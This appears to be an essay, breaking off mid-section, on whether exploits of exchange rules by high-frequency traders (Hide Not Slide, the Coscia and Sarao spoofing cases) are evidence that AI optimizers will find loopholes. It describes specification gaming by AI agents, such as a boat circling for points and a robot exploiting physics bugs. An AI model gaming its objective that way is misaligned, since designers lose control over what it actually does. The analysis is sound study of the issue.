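# Whether high-frequency trading exploits are evidence about how automated optimizers behave

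## How trading rules are exploited, and why it matters who finds the gap

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading that profits partly from processing signals and handling orders very fast. HFT firms trade on electronic exchanges, which are largely sets of rules about which order trades first, at what price, and what a trader may cancel and when. For decades, some firms have made money from gaps in those rules, by using the rules in ways their writers had not planned for.

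AI researchers study something that looks similar, in which a system trained to raise a score sometimes does so in a way they did not intend. The trading record might therefore be early evidence about automated optimizers, which are systems that select actions or strategies by a measured score without a person choosing each one. How good the evidence is depends on whether a person or the system noticed the gap. A computer that sends ten thousand orders a day to exploit a rule may only be carrying out a person's idea.

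### The order book

Most of this trading happens in a limit order book, a list of all the buy and sell orders that have not yet been filled. A limit order names a price ("buy at $10.00 or lower") and waits in the list. A market order trades immediately against the orders already there. The investor guide *Types of Orders*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that a market order guarantees the trade but not the price, while a limit order fixes the worst acceptable price but may never trade.

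Suppose the book for one share looks like this (the names and numbers are invented):

| Side | Price | Shares waiting, in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 (Dev) |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 (Cora) |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 (Ana), then 400 (Ben) |
| Buy | $9.99 | 600 (Eli) |

The highest buy price, $10.00, is the bid, and the lowest sell price, $10.02, is the ask. The two-cent difference is the spread, and the point halfway between them, $10.01, is the mid-price. Most exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first, according to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015). This rule is called price-time priority. Suppose a market order arrives to sell 300 shares. Ana and Ben both bid $10.00, but Ana's order arrived first, so she buys 200 and Ben buys the other 100. A market order to buy 400 shares would instead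 take Cora's 300 at $10.02 and then 100 of Dev's at $10.03, for an average price of $10.0225.

Real rulebooks are more complicated. Under Rule 4757, as Nasdaq (2022) filed it with the SEC, an order hidden from public view ranks behind every displayed order at the same price, even one that arrived later. An incoming order also executes at the waiting order's price if that is better, so a seller willing to accept $9 receives $10 from a buyer already waiting at that price. Traders can cancel an order at any time before it executes (*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, 2010).

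Speed pays here. A newcomer who wants to buy at $10.00 joins the queue behind Ben, but she might have been ahead of him if she had arrived a few microseconds sooner. And if news lifts the value of the share to $10.10, whoever buys Cora's 300 shares at $10.02 before she cancels her order gains eight cents a share, or $24.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a request for public comment, said that HFT had no clear definition and listed the traits people usually attached to it. The firms use very fast programs to generate and send orders. They rent space for their servers beside the exchange's own (co-location) and buy its direct data feed. They hold positions briefly, cancel many orders soon after placing them, and try to end the day holding little. Estimates at the time typically put HFT at half or more of US share trading. European law has a tighter test, which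 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reproduces in its glossary. The FCA's entry, *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, requires low-delay infrastructure, high message rates, and a system that initiates, generates, routes or executes orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". Trading can meet that last condition even if a person devised the whole strategy, wrote the program and set every number in it, as long as nobody approves the orders one by one.

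### What counts as an exploit

An exploit here means a profitable use of a market's rules or systems, lawful or not, that falls outside the rules' stated purpose. The definition is inexact, and a few related practices partly fit it.

Ordinary arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a near equivalent, where it is expensive. The SEC's example is an exchange-traded fund, a tradable share in a basket of stocks. If the fund costs $50.10 and the basket $50.00, a trader can buy the basket, sell the fund and keep the ten cents. Rule-makers have little reason to object, because the trade pulls the two prices together. Trades on stale prices are harder to classify. A firm with a faster data feed can see that a price has moved and trade with someone still offering the old one, as with Cora. This has the form of arbitrage and also corrects a wrong price, but the opportunity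 exists because the market's data systems deliver the same news to some traders before others. The SEC discussed it separately from arbitrage, under strategies that may "exploit structural vulnerabilities". It seems fair to count the trade as an exploit when the profit comes entirely from the delay.

A software bug makes a program do something other than what the rule prescribes. Most bugs in trading systems just lose somebody money, and nobody profits from them on purpose. A bug that can be exploited for profit is a borderline case. Nasdaq's rule, for example, is that hidden orders wait behind displayed ones. If an exchange had the same rule, its program might mistakenly move a hidden order to the front whenever the owner reduced its size. A trader who benefited once by accident would only have encountered a bug. A trader or program that kept resizing hidden orders because it was profitable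 would be exploiting the exchange's software, even though the written rule has no gap. A careful reader can find a gap in a written rule, but a gap between the rule and the program shows up only when somebody tries things.

Fraud requires deceit or a broken duty. A broker who uses a client's confidential order to trade ahead of that client commits a form of front running, and doesn't need a gap in the exchange's rules to do it. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. It is both a fraud and an exploit, because it uses the ordinary freedom to cancel orders to deceive other traders. Sometimes it is unclear whether there was any deceit. Some dealers promise to fill orders at the best price displayed anywhere in the market, up to a limit. Suppose the best bid is $10.00 and a dealer has promised to buy up to 5,000 shares at the best bid. A trader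 posts an order to buy 100 shares at $10.01, which becomes the new best bid, and then sells the dealer 5,000 shares at that price, receiving an extra $50. The small order was genuine, in that anyone could have traded with it, but its only purpose was to move the reference price. Evidently the SEC also found it hard to say whether this was improper. In its release, it described the manoeuvre among the structural strategies and asked whether firms could profit from it, but a few pages later it gave a very similar trick, on private venues that do not display their orders, as an example of "improper behavior".

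### Specification gaming

The corresponding term in AI is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. The standard illustration is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), for which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent (a program that observes a situation and chooses actions) on the video game CoastRunners. The goal of the game, as most people understand it, is to finish the race quickly. Players earn points only for hitting targets laid out along the course, not for progress round it. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect racing well and trained the agent on it.

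The agent found a lagoon off the main route where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The experiment was first described in a post by OpenAI, but *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, attributes it to Google DeepMind. DeepMind's own researchers cite Amodei and Clark as the source when they retell the story in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The AFM report also says the agent learned to finish as fast as possible. That misses what went wrong, because nothing in the agent's reward depended on finishing.

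The boat in one old game shows that this can happen, but it is very little evidence of how often. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples, some of them much like the paying bug above. For example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting faults in the simulated physics. They blame the task description rather than the learning method, and add that a better learning method may find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss.

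An exploit in a market is not automatically specification gaming. OpenAI both wrote the boat's objective and was surprised by the result. In a market, the exchange writes the rules, while the trading firm writes the program's objective, which is profit. A program that makes money from a gap in the exchange's rules may be doing exactly what the firm built it to do, in which case the firm has no reason to be surprised. The case resembles the boat only when the firm's designers did not have that way of making money in mind, for instance if a trained agent learned spoofing by trial and error.

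### Two ways of training a trading program

Whether a program can surprise its designers in this way depends a good deal on how they train it. In supervised learning, people train a model to predict a known answer. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, which reports on an investigation of Dutch trading firms in 2022, gives the example of a firm that wants to predict the mid-price of a share one second from now. The firm takes past market data, which includes the price a second later, and the training procedure adjusts the weight on each input until the model's outputs are close to the recorded prices. The model outputs a forecast, and a separate line of code that a programmer wrote turns the forecast into an action, such as "if the price will be higher, buy".

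In reinforcement learning (RL), the method used to train the boat, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It tries actions in a simulated or real market and repeats more often those that tended to precede a good result. In the AFM's example, a model learns that placing a buy order at the fifth-best price in the book contributed most to past profitable runs, so the program places its order there. The programmer still defines the action space, the set of moves available to the system, but does not know in advance which of them it will pick.

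### One strategy, four jobs

Any automated strategy involves four jobs: finding the idea, coding it as a program, tuning its numbers and executing it by sending orders. People and machines can divide these jobs in very different ways, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a small venue lets people trade at the main exchange's mid-price but copies that price only once every ten milliseconds. If the bid and ask on the main exchange jump from $10.00 and $10.02 to $10.05 and $10.07, the mid-price rises from $10.01 to $10.06, but for a few milliseconds people can still buy at $10.01 on the small venue. Anyone who buys there and sells on the main exchange at $10.05 makes four cents a share before fees.

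Maya, a trader, finds the gap before anyone writes code, when she reads the sentence about ten milliseconds in the venue's technical manual and sees what it implies. A colleague then writes a program that buys *n* shares at the venue and sells them on the main exchange whenever the main mid-price has risen by at least *x* cents since the venue's last update. A one-cent rise is too small, because selling at the bid instead of the mid-price gives up that cent and the fees turn the trade into a loss. To choose *x* and *n*, the firm has a computer test a thousand pairs of values on last year's data and keep the most profitable, say three cents and 200 shares. The program then runs without anyone looking at the individual orders.

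An automated optimizer tuned *x* and *n*, selecting by a measured score without anyone choosing each candidate. But every pair of numbers it could try was a version of Maya's idea, so no pair would have found a different gap. Adding a supervised model would not change this much. If the firm used a forecast of the next second's price to refine the trigger, the forecast would improve the timing of a trade that Maya had already thought of.

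Now suppose a second firm, without Maya, builds a simulation of both markets. Its engineers include the ten-millisecond delay simply because they are copying how the venue behaves. They give an RL agent a few possible actions (buy, sell, cancel or wait, on either market) and reward it with the day's profit. At first it trades more or less at random and loses money. Now and then it happens to buy on the small venue just after a jump and sell on the main exchange. This makes a profit, so training makes the agent more likely to repeat the sequence. After enough simulated days, the agent does what Maya's program does. People coded the simulation, the actions and the reward, but nobody wrote the strategy, and the firm may not realise that the delay can be exploited until someone goes through the trades.

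Even in this version, people contributed to the discovery. If the engineers had left the small venue out of the action space, or simulated it with instant updates, the agent could not have discovered anything there. How much of the discovery can be credited to the agent depends largely on how wide the action space is and how realistic the simulation is.

The two firms might look identical to the exchange, with both sending the same orders within the same few milliseconds for the same four cents. A list of known exploits therefore can't show which kind of firm produced them. To find out, we need evidence from inside the firms about who had the idea, what the program could vary, and what it was free to try. In Maya's firm, a person saw the opening and the machines then exploited it. If people also found the openings in most real cases, what can we learn about trained systems from the trading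 record?

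## What the argument from trading to AI claims, and what would support it

Written out in steps, the argument from trading to AI goes roughly like this:

1. Exchange rules capture what a market is for only imperfectly.
2. Profit-seekers found the gaps and used them.
3. Trained AI systems also pursue a score.
4. So trained systems will find gaps too.

Hardly anyone has defended it in exactly this form. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, comes closest.

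Exchange rules are clearly imperfect. An exchange wants fair prices and plenty of willing buyers and sellers, but its rules can only cover matters such as who trades first and who may cancel. Profit is also an imperfect measure of value to consumers. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2018) treats profit as society's stand-in for that value, much as patient volumes stand in for a hospital's performance, and argues that competitors corrupt any such stand-in by making it a target. But an exchange doesn't choose profit as the traders' goal, so the market's counterpart to a badly chosen AI reward is the combination of the rules and the profit motive.

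"Profit-seekers found the gaps" is more ambiguous, because a profit-seeker could be a firm or, in a weaker sense, a program whose score is profit. If the step means that firms found the gaps, it is true almost by definition, because the firms ended up with the money. But in the earlier example, Maya found the gap by reading a manual, and the computer only handled the tuning and execution. Even a hundred cases like hers would only show what people can find by reading manuals.

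Whether a trained system pursues a score in the relevant sense depends on how it was trained. A trading agent trained by reinforcement learning pursues profit in a fairly literal way. A supervised model could become extremely accurate without leading to any kind of trading order that a programmer had not already provided for.

Even then, the conclusion needs the further premise that trained systems also have whatever enabled people to find the gaps. Maya wanted a profit, but she could also read the manual, and she knew that someone who has the new price can profit from an old one. The RL agent in the other firm had no such knowledge and found the same trade by chance. Maya's success through reading is therefore not evidence that trial and error is a good way to find gaps.

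### Three claims in one conclusion

"Trained systems will find gaps too" can draw support from three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The claim about rules is that when profit incentives are strong, rules contain gaps that someone will find. It doesn't depend on who finds them. Exploits that kept appearing on exchanges with quite different rules, even after those rules were carefully rewritten, would support the claim. If well-funded traders studied rulebooks for years and found no gaps, that would count against it.

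The claim about searchers is that automated optimizers find such gaps without anyone directing them there. One well-documented case of a system settling on an exploit that nobody on its team had in mind would show that this can happen. To learn how often it happens, researchers would have to give many systems a market with a known gap, the moves needed to exploit it and plenty of training, then count both the failures and the successes. Schneier distinguishes an AI told to look for profitable loopholes from one that exploits a loophole inadvertently while pursuing some other goal. Either system may find the loophole itself, so both kinds of case could count as evidence. A case would not count if a person had pointed the system to the particular gap or built the program around it.

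The claim about pace and kind is that the speed, type and repair of trading exploits predict those of AI systems. Testing it requires the dates when a rule came in, when somebody first exploited it, and when the rule-maker closed the gap. The intervals between these dates can vary a great deal even within one set of rules. A 2017 US tax law capped the deduction for property taxes, and someone thought of paying the 2018 bill before the cap applied. According to Schneier, the tax authority ruled on the manoeuvre before the year was out. The same law contained a typo that taxed military death benefits as earned income, and it was still there when he wrote in April 2021, although everyone agreed that it was a mistake. Nobody profited from the typo, so it was a bug and not an exploit, but it shows that repair can depend more on who has the power to change a rule than on how hard the fault is to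 see.

Testing this claim requires comparable dates from both trading and AI systems. Suppose trading firms usually exploited a new rule within a month. That finding would be equally likely whether AI systems turn out to be as quick, much quicker or much slower.

### What twenty human discoveries would prove

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds on the claim by 10, a ratio of 1/10 divides them by 10, and a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

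Suppose someone lists twenty known exploits (an invented number) and traces each one to a person. At first, this looks like strong evidence that machines don't find exploits. If machines find none, the probability that all twenty trace to people is 1, because only people could have found them.

Suppose instead that machines free to choose their actions did 5 percent of all the searching, and were as good at it as people. Each exploit would then have a 95 percent chance of having been found by a person, and the chance that people found all twenty would be 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36. If machines find nothing, that chance is 1, so the likelihood ratio for capable machines, against machines that find nothing, is also about 0.36. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would lower the probability of capable machines from 50 percent to about 26 percent, a modest change given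 that people found all twenty.

The record may also underrepresent exploits that machines found, for instance if regulators find it easier to prove a case when a trader has written the plan down. If machine discoveries are a third as likely as human ones to get onto the list, then for every 95 human discoveries that could appear, machines contribute the equivalent of 1.67 instead of 5. Their expected share of the list is then about 1.7 percent. The chance of an all-human list rises to about 0.71, and the person who started at 50 percent ends at about 41 percent.

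The machines' share of the searching matters most, as the same calculation with other shares shows:

| Machines' share of the searching | Chance of twenty human finders, if all exploits are equally likely to be recorded | Same, if machine-found exploits are a third as likely to be recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.000001 | 0.003 |

If capable machines had done half the searching, an all-human list would be nearly impossible to explain, even with the recording bias. If they had done 1 percent, we would expect such a list either way. An all-human list therefore means little until someone estimates how much free searching machines did. That can't be estimated from the number of automated trades, because Maya's program might send millions of orders without doing any of the searching that matters here.

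A longer list would help, though perhaps less than one would hope. If machines did 5 percent of the searching, it would take 59 exploits, all found by humans, to bring the probability below 0.05, or 173 with the recording bias. The calculation also treats each discovery as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Traders copy one another and change jobs, and if the twenty exploits were variations on five original ideas, the relevant figure would be 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.77.

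None of this weakens the record as evidence about rules, because a gap exists regardless of whether a person or a machine found it. An investigator might pick ten rulebooks at random and find that traders have exploited six of them. That result would be about 77,000 times as probable if half of all rulebooks had a profitable gap that traders find as it would be if only one in twenty did. But if people found all six gaps, the same cases would provide almost no evidence about what machines can find.

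The record of trading exploits is selective, because people write about the exploits that made money or ended in court, and nobody compiles a list of the rules that traders failed to exploit. The known cases can show that many kinds of rules have gaps, which is a large part of the claim about rules, but they are a poor guide to what proportion of rules have them.

### The case for learning across kinds of optimizer

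A general argument about imperfect measures gives a reason to expect trading firms and trained systems to have something in common. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect measure of a goal tends to make the measure worse. For example, schools judged by test scores start to teach to the test. The mechanism requires only reward or selection, so in principle it applies to a trader on a bonus, an RL agent, and perhaps a whole market in which the less profitable firms close. The paper's abstract names economics, academia, machine learning and ecology as fields where people have described such failures, but it does not mention trading.

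This supports the claim about rules from outside finance. It gives less support to the claim about searchers, because systems under the same pressure to exploit gaps can differ in how far they are able to do so. A program that can vary only two numbers is under the same pressure to make money as one that can place any order, but it has far fewer ways to respond. John and colleagues also note that the failure is often only partial.

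Schneier discusses trading, and his view of it is more qualified than his warnings about AI hackers might suggest. He defines a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. He applies the idea to tax codes, frequent-flier schemes, ice hockey and finance, and calls the history of finance a history of hacks. His book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023) extends the argument. Harvard Magazine (2023) summarises the book's thesis, which is very nearly the claim about rules, as a generalisation about people: wherever rules and norms constrain a complex process, people find profitable ways to subvert its goals.

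Schneier writes that high-frequency trading (HFT) systems "aren't AI systems" but "automatic systems using human-generated rules and strategies". He calls them a precursor because they execute at superhuman speed, and he expects the larger change to come when trading systems begin to discover hacks as well as carry them out. He therefore treats HFT as evidence about how machines execute exploits, and only predicts that they will find them. Citing him for the view that HFT already shows machines finding exploits is a misreading.

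His grounds for the forecast come mostly from outside finance. In one example, a simulated football player that was supposed to shoot past the goalkeeper learned to kick the ball out of play, which forced the keeper to throw it back in and leave the goal open. In another, an AI system that was supposed to stack blocks was scored on the height of one block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. These examples are much better evidence about automated optimizers than his remarks on trading, because nobody suggested the tricks to the systems. As he acknowledges, they also come from simulations, where people had already spelled out all the rules.

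He contradicts himself about whether automated systems had already found hacks. He writes that hacking had so far been exclusively a human activity. But a few pages earlier, he describes how recommendation engines learned to push extreme content because it held people's attention, and says that "a pretty basic automated system found it on its own". If the recommendation example is right, a deployed commercial system had already done what he expected trading systems to do later.

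Schneier thought that finance was probably the first place to look for hacks generated by AI systems. Such a system needs formal rules, a goal and feedback on its performance, and markets provide all three. *When AIs Start Hacking* gives a similar reason, that financial systems are well specified and almost entirely digital. If he is right, a record of exploits found only by humans is slightly stronger evidence about machines when it comes from trading than when it comes from, say, ice hockey, because machines should have done well in trading. But this only matters if firms let machines search freely, and a firm could easily have good reasons not to.

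### The case against loose analogy

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* finds frequent confusion about how people use AI analogies and how to evaluate them. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* refers readers to a post by Matthew Barnett on how analogies mislead readers who treat them as arguments. People can also choose analogies to suit their conclusions. Someone who wants trained systems to look devious can compare them to spoofers, while someone who wants them to look harmless can choose the many trading programs that have done exactly what their programmers wrote. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither shows how often a trained system will surprise its designers.

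The most developed objection concerns a different comparison, between AI training and human evolution. Some researchers expect a sudden jump in AI abilities (a "sharp left turn") and cite the rapid growth of human abilities over a short period of evolutionary time. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) attributes the human jump to culture, which let people pass on what they learned directly. Other animals pass on their genes, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. On his rough figures, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, so even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances around 100,000 times faster than genes do.

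He argues that AI developers do not train systems in that wasteful way, so there is no comparable store of lost learning for a new process to release. Without that cause, the human jump is no evidence that AI systems will jump. He compares it to a company whose cars explode because it fitted landmines as hubcaps, a case from which other carmakers have nothing to learn.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this standard would rule out most or all arguments from comparable cases, since we usually understand something about the mechanism in the older case and it rarely carries over exactly. Pope replied that he had two specific mistakes in mind: treating the human jump as evidence for an AI jump, and trying to rescue evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development after that comparison has failed.

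Pope's subject is evolution, but his test is easy to apply to trading, where it gives a split result. The rules probably had profitable gaps because rule-writers can't foresee every use of a rule and because people look for gaps when there is money to be made. Both conditions have counterparts in AI training, so this part of the record passes the test. But if someone noticed a particular gap because they had years of trading experience and read a manual, the explanation involves abilities that an agent learning by trial and error does not have, and the case is not evidence about what the agent would find. Mowshowitz is right that one failed inference shouldn't discredit everything else we might learn from a domain, but the missing cause directly affects the claim about searchers.

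### Which similarities matter

The argument from trading to AI is an argument by analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard form: two things are alike in certain known respects, the first has some further feature, and so the second plausibly has it too. The strength of such arguments varies enormously. As an example of very weak support, the entry cites Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that it was "not unreasonable" to think the other planets had inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons.

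High-frequency trading and AI both involve software that acts faster than people can follow and pursues a numerical goal. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, and by that standard these similarities make trading look like an excellent model for AI. But a trading program's speed explains how it carries out a trade and doesn't explain how anyone thought of the trade.

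Mary Hesse's work from 1966 helps to sort the relevant resemblances from the rest. She set out an analogy as a table with one column for each domain. Resemblances run horizontally, between the columns. The vertical relations, within a column, include the causal ones: what in this domain brings about the feature we want to infer in the other? Applied to trading and AI, with the feature being that someone or something finds a gap, her table might look like this:

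| Trading | Trained AI system | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| The rules permit profitable moves that their writers did not plan for | The environment permits high-scoring moves that its designers did not plan for | Similar |
| Whoever finds such a move makes money | Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely | Similar |
| Programs act faster than people | Programs act faster than people | Similar, but explains only the executing |
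| A person notices the gap by reading, reasoning or experimenting | The system must reach the gap through moves it can try or rules it can read | Depends on the system |
| Fines, disgrace and lack of time hold people back | Nothing similar holds the system back unless its designers arrange it | Different |

The claim about rules rests mainly on the top two rows, where the match is good. The claim about searchers also needs the fourth row, where the match depends on the system. An agent that can only buy, sell, cancel or wait shares almost none of the traits that explain Maya's discovery, while a system that can read the manual is more like her. The last row is a difference that may strengthen the argument. Schneier points out that even ruthless people worry about their reputations and run out of time, so a system without those limits might exploit gaps that people had noticed and left alone.

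A single difference can also defeat an analogy if it concerns the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. In 1932 the House of Lords held the manufacturer liable, partly because she had no chance to inspect the drink. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. But a workman who sued over a defective crane could not rely on the principle, even though his case resembled the lift case in most respects, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

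No formula determines which differences are of this sort. The philosopher Paul Bartha (2020), who has his own theory of analogy, agrees with John Norton that no universal formal scheme exists for such reasoning. Judging the fourth row therefore requires facts about particular systems, such as what they could read, what they could try and how long they trained. Even a good analogy usually shows only that its conclusion is worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Meperidine did turn out to be an effective painkiller, but establishing this took tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people.

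## How the known exploits were found

Maya is invented, but for several real exploits there are emails, testimony or regulators' findings about where the idea came from. For each, we can ask who had the idea, what information prompted it, who wrote the program, and which document supports the answer. The fullest record concerns Hide Not Slide, an order type introduced in 2009 by Direct Edge, which ran two electronic stock markets in the US.

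### Hide Not Slide

A 2005 SEC rule requires exchanges to have their members reasonably avoid displaying orders that would "lock" the market. A bid locks the market if it equals the lowest ask on any exchange. Suppose a trader sent Direct Edge a bid of $10.02 when the lowest ask was $10.02 on another exchange. Direct Edge could not display the bid at that price, so it "slid" the bid to $10.01. Once the other exchange's ask was gone, Direct Edge moved the bid back to $10.02 but gave it a new arrival time, which put it behind any bids already at that price.

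A trader may bid $10.02 for shares already on sale at $10.02 because many exchanges pay a small rebate to the trader whose order was waiting and charge a fee to the trader who trades with it. In ThinkAdvisor's *'Hide Not Slide' Orders Were Slippery and Hidden*, the columnist Matt Levine gives the example of a share priced at $10.01, which might cost about $10.008 after the rebate or $10.013 after the fee. That difference of half a cent a share matters a great deal to a firm that trades in very large volumes.

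With Hide Not Slide, Direct Edge displayed the bid at $10.01 but also held it hidden at $10.02, where it could trade and kept its original arrival time. When the competing ask disappeared, Direct Edge displayed the bid at $10.02 without changing its place in the queue. The bid therefore traded ahead of ordinary bids that Direct Edge had slid down and back up, even those that had arrived earlier.

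The SEC's *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc* (2015) describes how the order type originated. It settled charges against Direct Edge's two exchanges, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. From late 2008, a high-frequency trading firm that the SEC calls Trading Firm A pressed Direct Edge for an alternative to sliding. The firm complained that it was losing its place in the queue to later orders and paying fees on some orders when it had expected rebates. It also described the order it wanted, which would "hide" at its original price and "light up" when conditions allowed, without losing its place in the queue. In return, the firm would probably send 12 to 15 million orders a day, up from 4 to 5 million. Direct Edge stood to earn more from the extra volume, and it began to introduce the order type in May 2009.

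The trading firms then helped to refine it. Direct Edge planned to add another kind of order, which would trade only at the mid-price, and to rank it ahead of Hide Not Slide orders. When it consulted Trading Firm A and a second firm, Trading Firm B, both objected, and Direct Edge reversed the ranking. Firm B also wanted a change to "post only" orders, which normally wait in the book to earn the rebate. It wanted them to trade immediately, and pay the fee, whenever the better price would more than make up for the lost rebate. Direct Edge programmed that change on EDGX as well.

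Direct Edge emailed its subscribers about the new order type on 27 May 2009 and posted the notice on its website, and the trade magazine The Trade reported the launch with a worked price example. But Direct Edge soon changed how the order type behaved and didn't update the notice. The rules it filed with the SEC described a single sliding process and never mentioned Hide Not Slide. The SEC found that Direct Edge had given a full and accurate description to only some members, including both trading firms. The published rules stayed wrong from July 2010, when the two markets became registered exchanges, until late 2014. The SEC (2015) announced a $14 million penalty and called the case its first to focus mainly on stock exchange order types.

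Haim Bodek, who had started a high-frequency firm called Trading Machines, learned of the order type at a party. Levine quotes a 2012 Wall Street Journal article in which Bodek said that his firm's profits had fallen by more than $10,000 a day in 2009. He suspected a bug in his code. On 2 December 2009, at Direct Edge's holiday party, he spoke to the company's sales director, Eugene Davidovich. By Bodek's account, Davidovich told him that his code had no bug and that he was using the wrong order type. Bodek later took the matter to the SEC, whose findings support his main point, that Direct Edge built the order type for high-frequency firms. Bodek is the only source for the conversation at the party.

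### Can a firm find a gap by asking for it?

Trading Firm A noticed that one of Direct Edge's procedures was costing it money and asked Direct Edge to write a different one. This is closer to lobbying than to hacking, because the firm did not discover an unnoticed consequence of the existing procedures and quietly use it. From Direct Edge's point of view, the firms were using Hide Not Slide exactly as intended. The SEC's complaint was about disclosure, and according to the exchanges' later owner, the SEC did not allege that the order type itself was inappropriate.

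The SEC's rule restricted the orders that members could display, and Hide Not Slide displayed one price while the order could trade at another. This still required something like a discovery, because somebody had to see that an order could keep its place at a price it was not allowed to show. But that person may not have worked for Trading Firm A, which told Direct Edge that other trading venues already offered something similar. The SEC established where Direct Edge got the idea, but the idea may have begun elsewhere. The SEC also didn't explain how the firm first noticed that it was losing its place. Someone may have worked it out from the rules, or looked at a computer's summary of the firm's trades and wondered why the fees were so high.

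A trading agent that can only send orders could not have made the request, which involved telephoning Direct Edge and promising it ten million more orders a day. Bodek's problem, discovering how to use the order type once it existed, was much easier for a machine. Direct Edge's technical specification gave the order type a one-letter code, "h", in one field of the order message. A program that tried every permitted code in that field and compared the profits could in principle have learned to use "h" without any information about what it meant. Bodek needed a salesman to tell him about the order type, so he evidently had no such program running, or it had not worked.

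Hide Not Slide also had at least one effect that nobody seems to have requested. Suppose someone on EDGX was already offering shares at $8.00 when a post-only Hide Not Slide bid of $8.00 arrived. Because the bid was post-only, it waited instead of trading with that offer. If a second seller then offered shares at $8.00, the bid traded with the second seller ahead of the first. Some members complained, and Direct Edge corrected the program in September 2010. People appear to have noticed the fault because it hurt them, and the SEC did not report that anyone had exploited it deliberately.

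### Programs that traders commissioned

In two spoofing cases, the trader and the programmer were different people, so their exchanges show the finding and the coding separately.

Michael Coscia traded commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something such as copper at a fixed price on a later date. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, upheld his conviction for spoofing and fraud and described one round of his copper trading. Coscia first offered to sell five contracts at 32,755 (in the exchange's price units), which was above the market price. His program then placed large buy orders at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750. These made demand seem to be rising, and he sold his five contracts. The program then did the reverse. It bid for five contracts at 32,750 and placed orders to sell 184 contracts, so that supply seemed plentiful and the price fell to his bid. It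 then cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times over roughly ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

Coscia said in a deposition that the idea had come from watching the screen "for years or weeks". He had noticed that people traded more when the orders on one side of the market were much larger than those on the other. Jeremiah Park wrote the programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Park understood this to mean that Coscia wanted other firms' algorithms to react. He designed the large orders to avoid being filled. The program cancelled them after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as someone filled part of them, or once the small order had traded in full. Coscia argued in his defence that his orders were real and anyone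 could have traded with them. He and the prosecutors disagreed about what he had intended, but by both accounts the idea was his and Park turned it into code.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2015) accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index, of creating artificial prices on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, partly with an automated "layering" program. Layering is a form of spoofing in which a trader places orders at several prices. One of the 12 days was 6 May 2010, the date of the Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

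The Department of Justice's (2015) indictment of Sarao quotes his emails to a software programmer. On 26 January 2009 he reported that a feature called the "matrix" was running, and that they now had to make it workable "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed". Six days later he asked for a change to another feature and explained, "If I am short I want to spoof it". (A trader who is short gains when the price falls.) These emails are clear evidence that Sarao had the idea before the program did anything.

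Sarao may also have practised by hand. According to the National Law Review, an FBI agent alleged that since September 2008, about four months before the emails, Sarao had been entering and cancelling orders before the market opened. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he kept spoofing manually alongside the program, at times to strengthen its effect. He presumably didn't invent the trick, since he could use the word "spoof" in an email and expect a programmer to understand it. When Congress banned spoofing in 2010, it also described the conduct as "commonly known to the trade" by that name. Coscia's and Sarao's cases are therefore good evidence about who directed the two programs, but they probably shouldn't count as separate discoveries of a gap.

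### Athena's Gravy

The SEC (2014) found that Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York, had made bursts of trades in the last two seconds of almost every trading day for six months, and had manipulated the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq stocks. This practice is called marking the close. A small change in price is worth more at the close than at noon, because other people use the closing price to value their holdings and settle trades.

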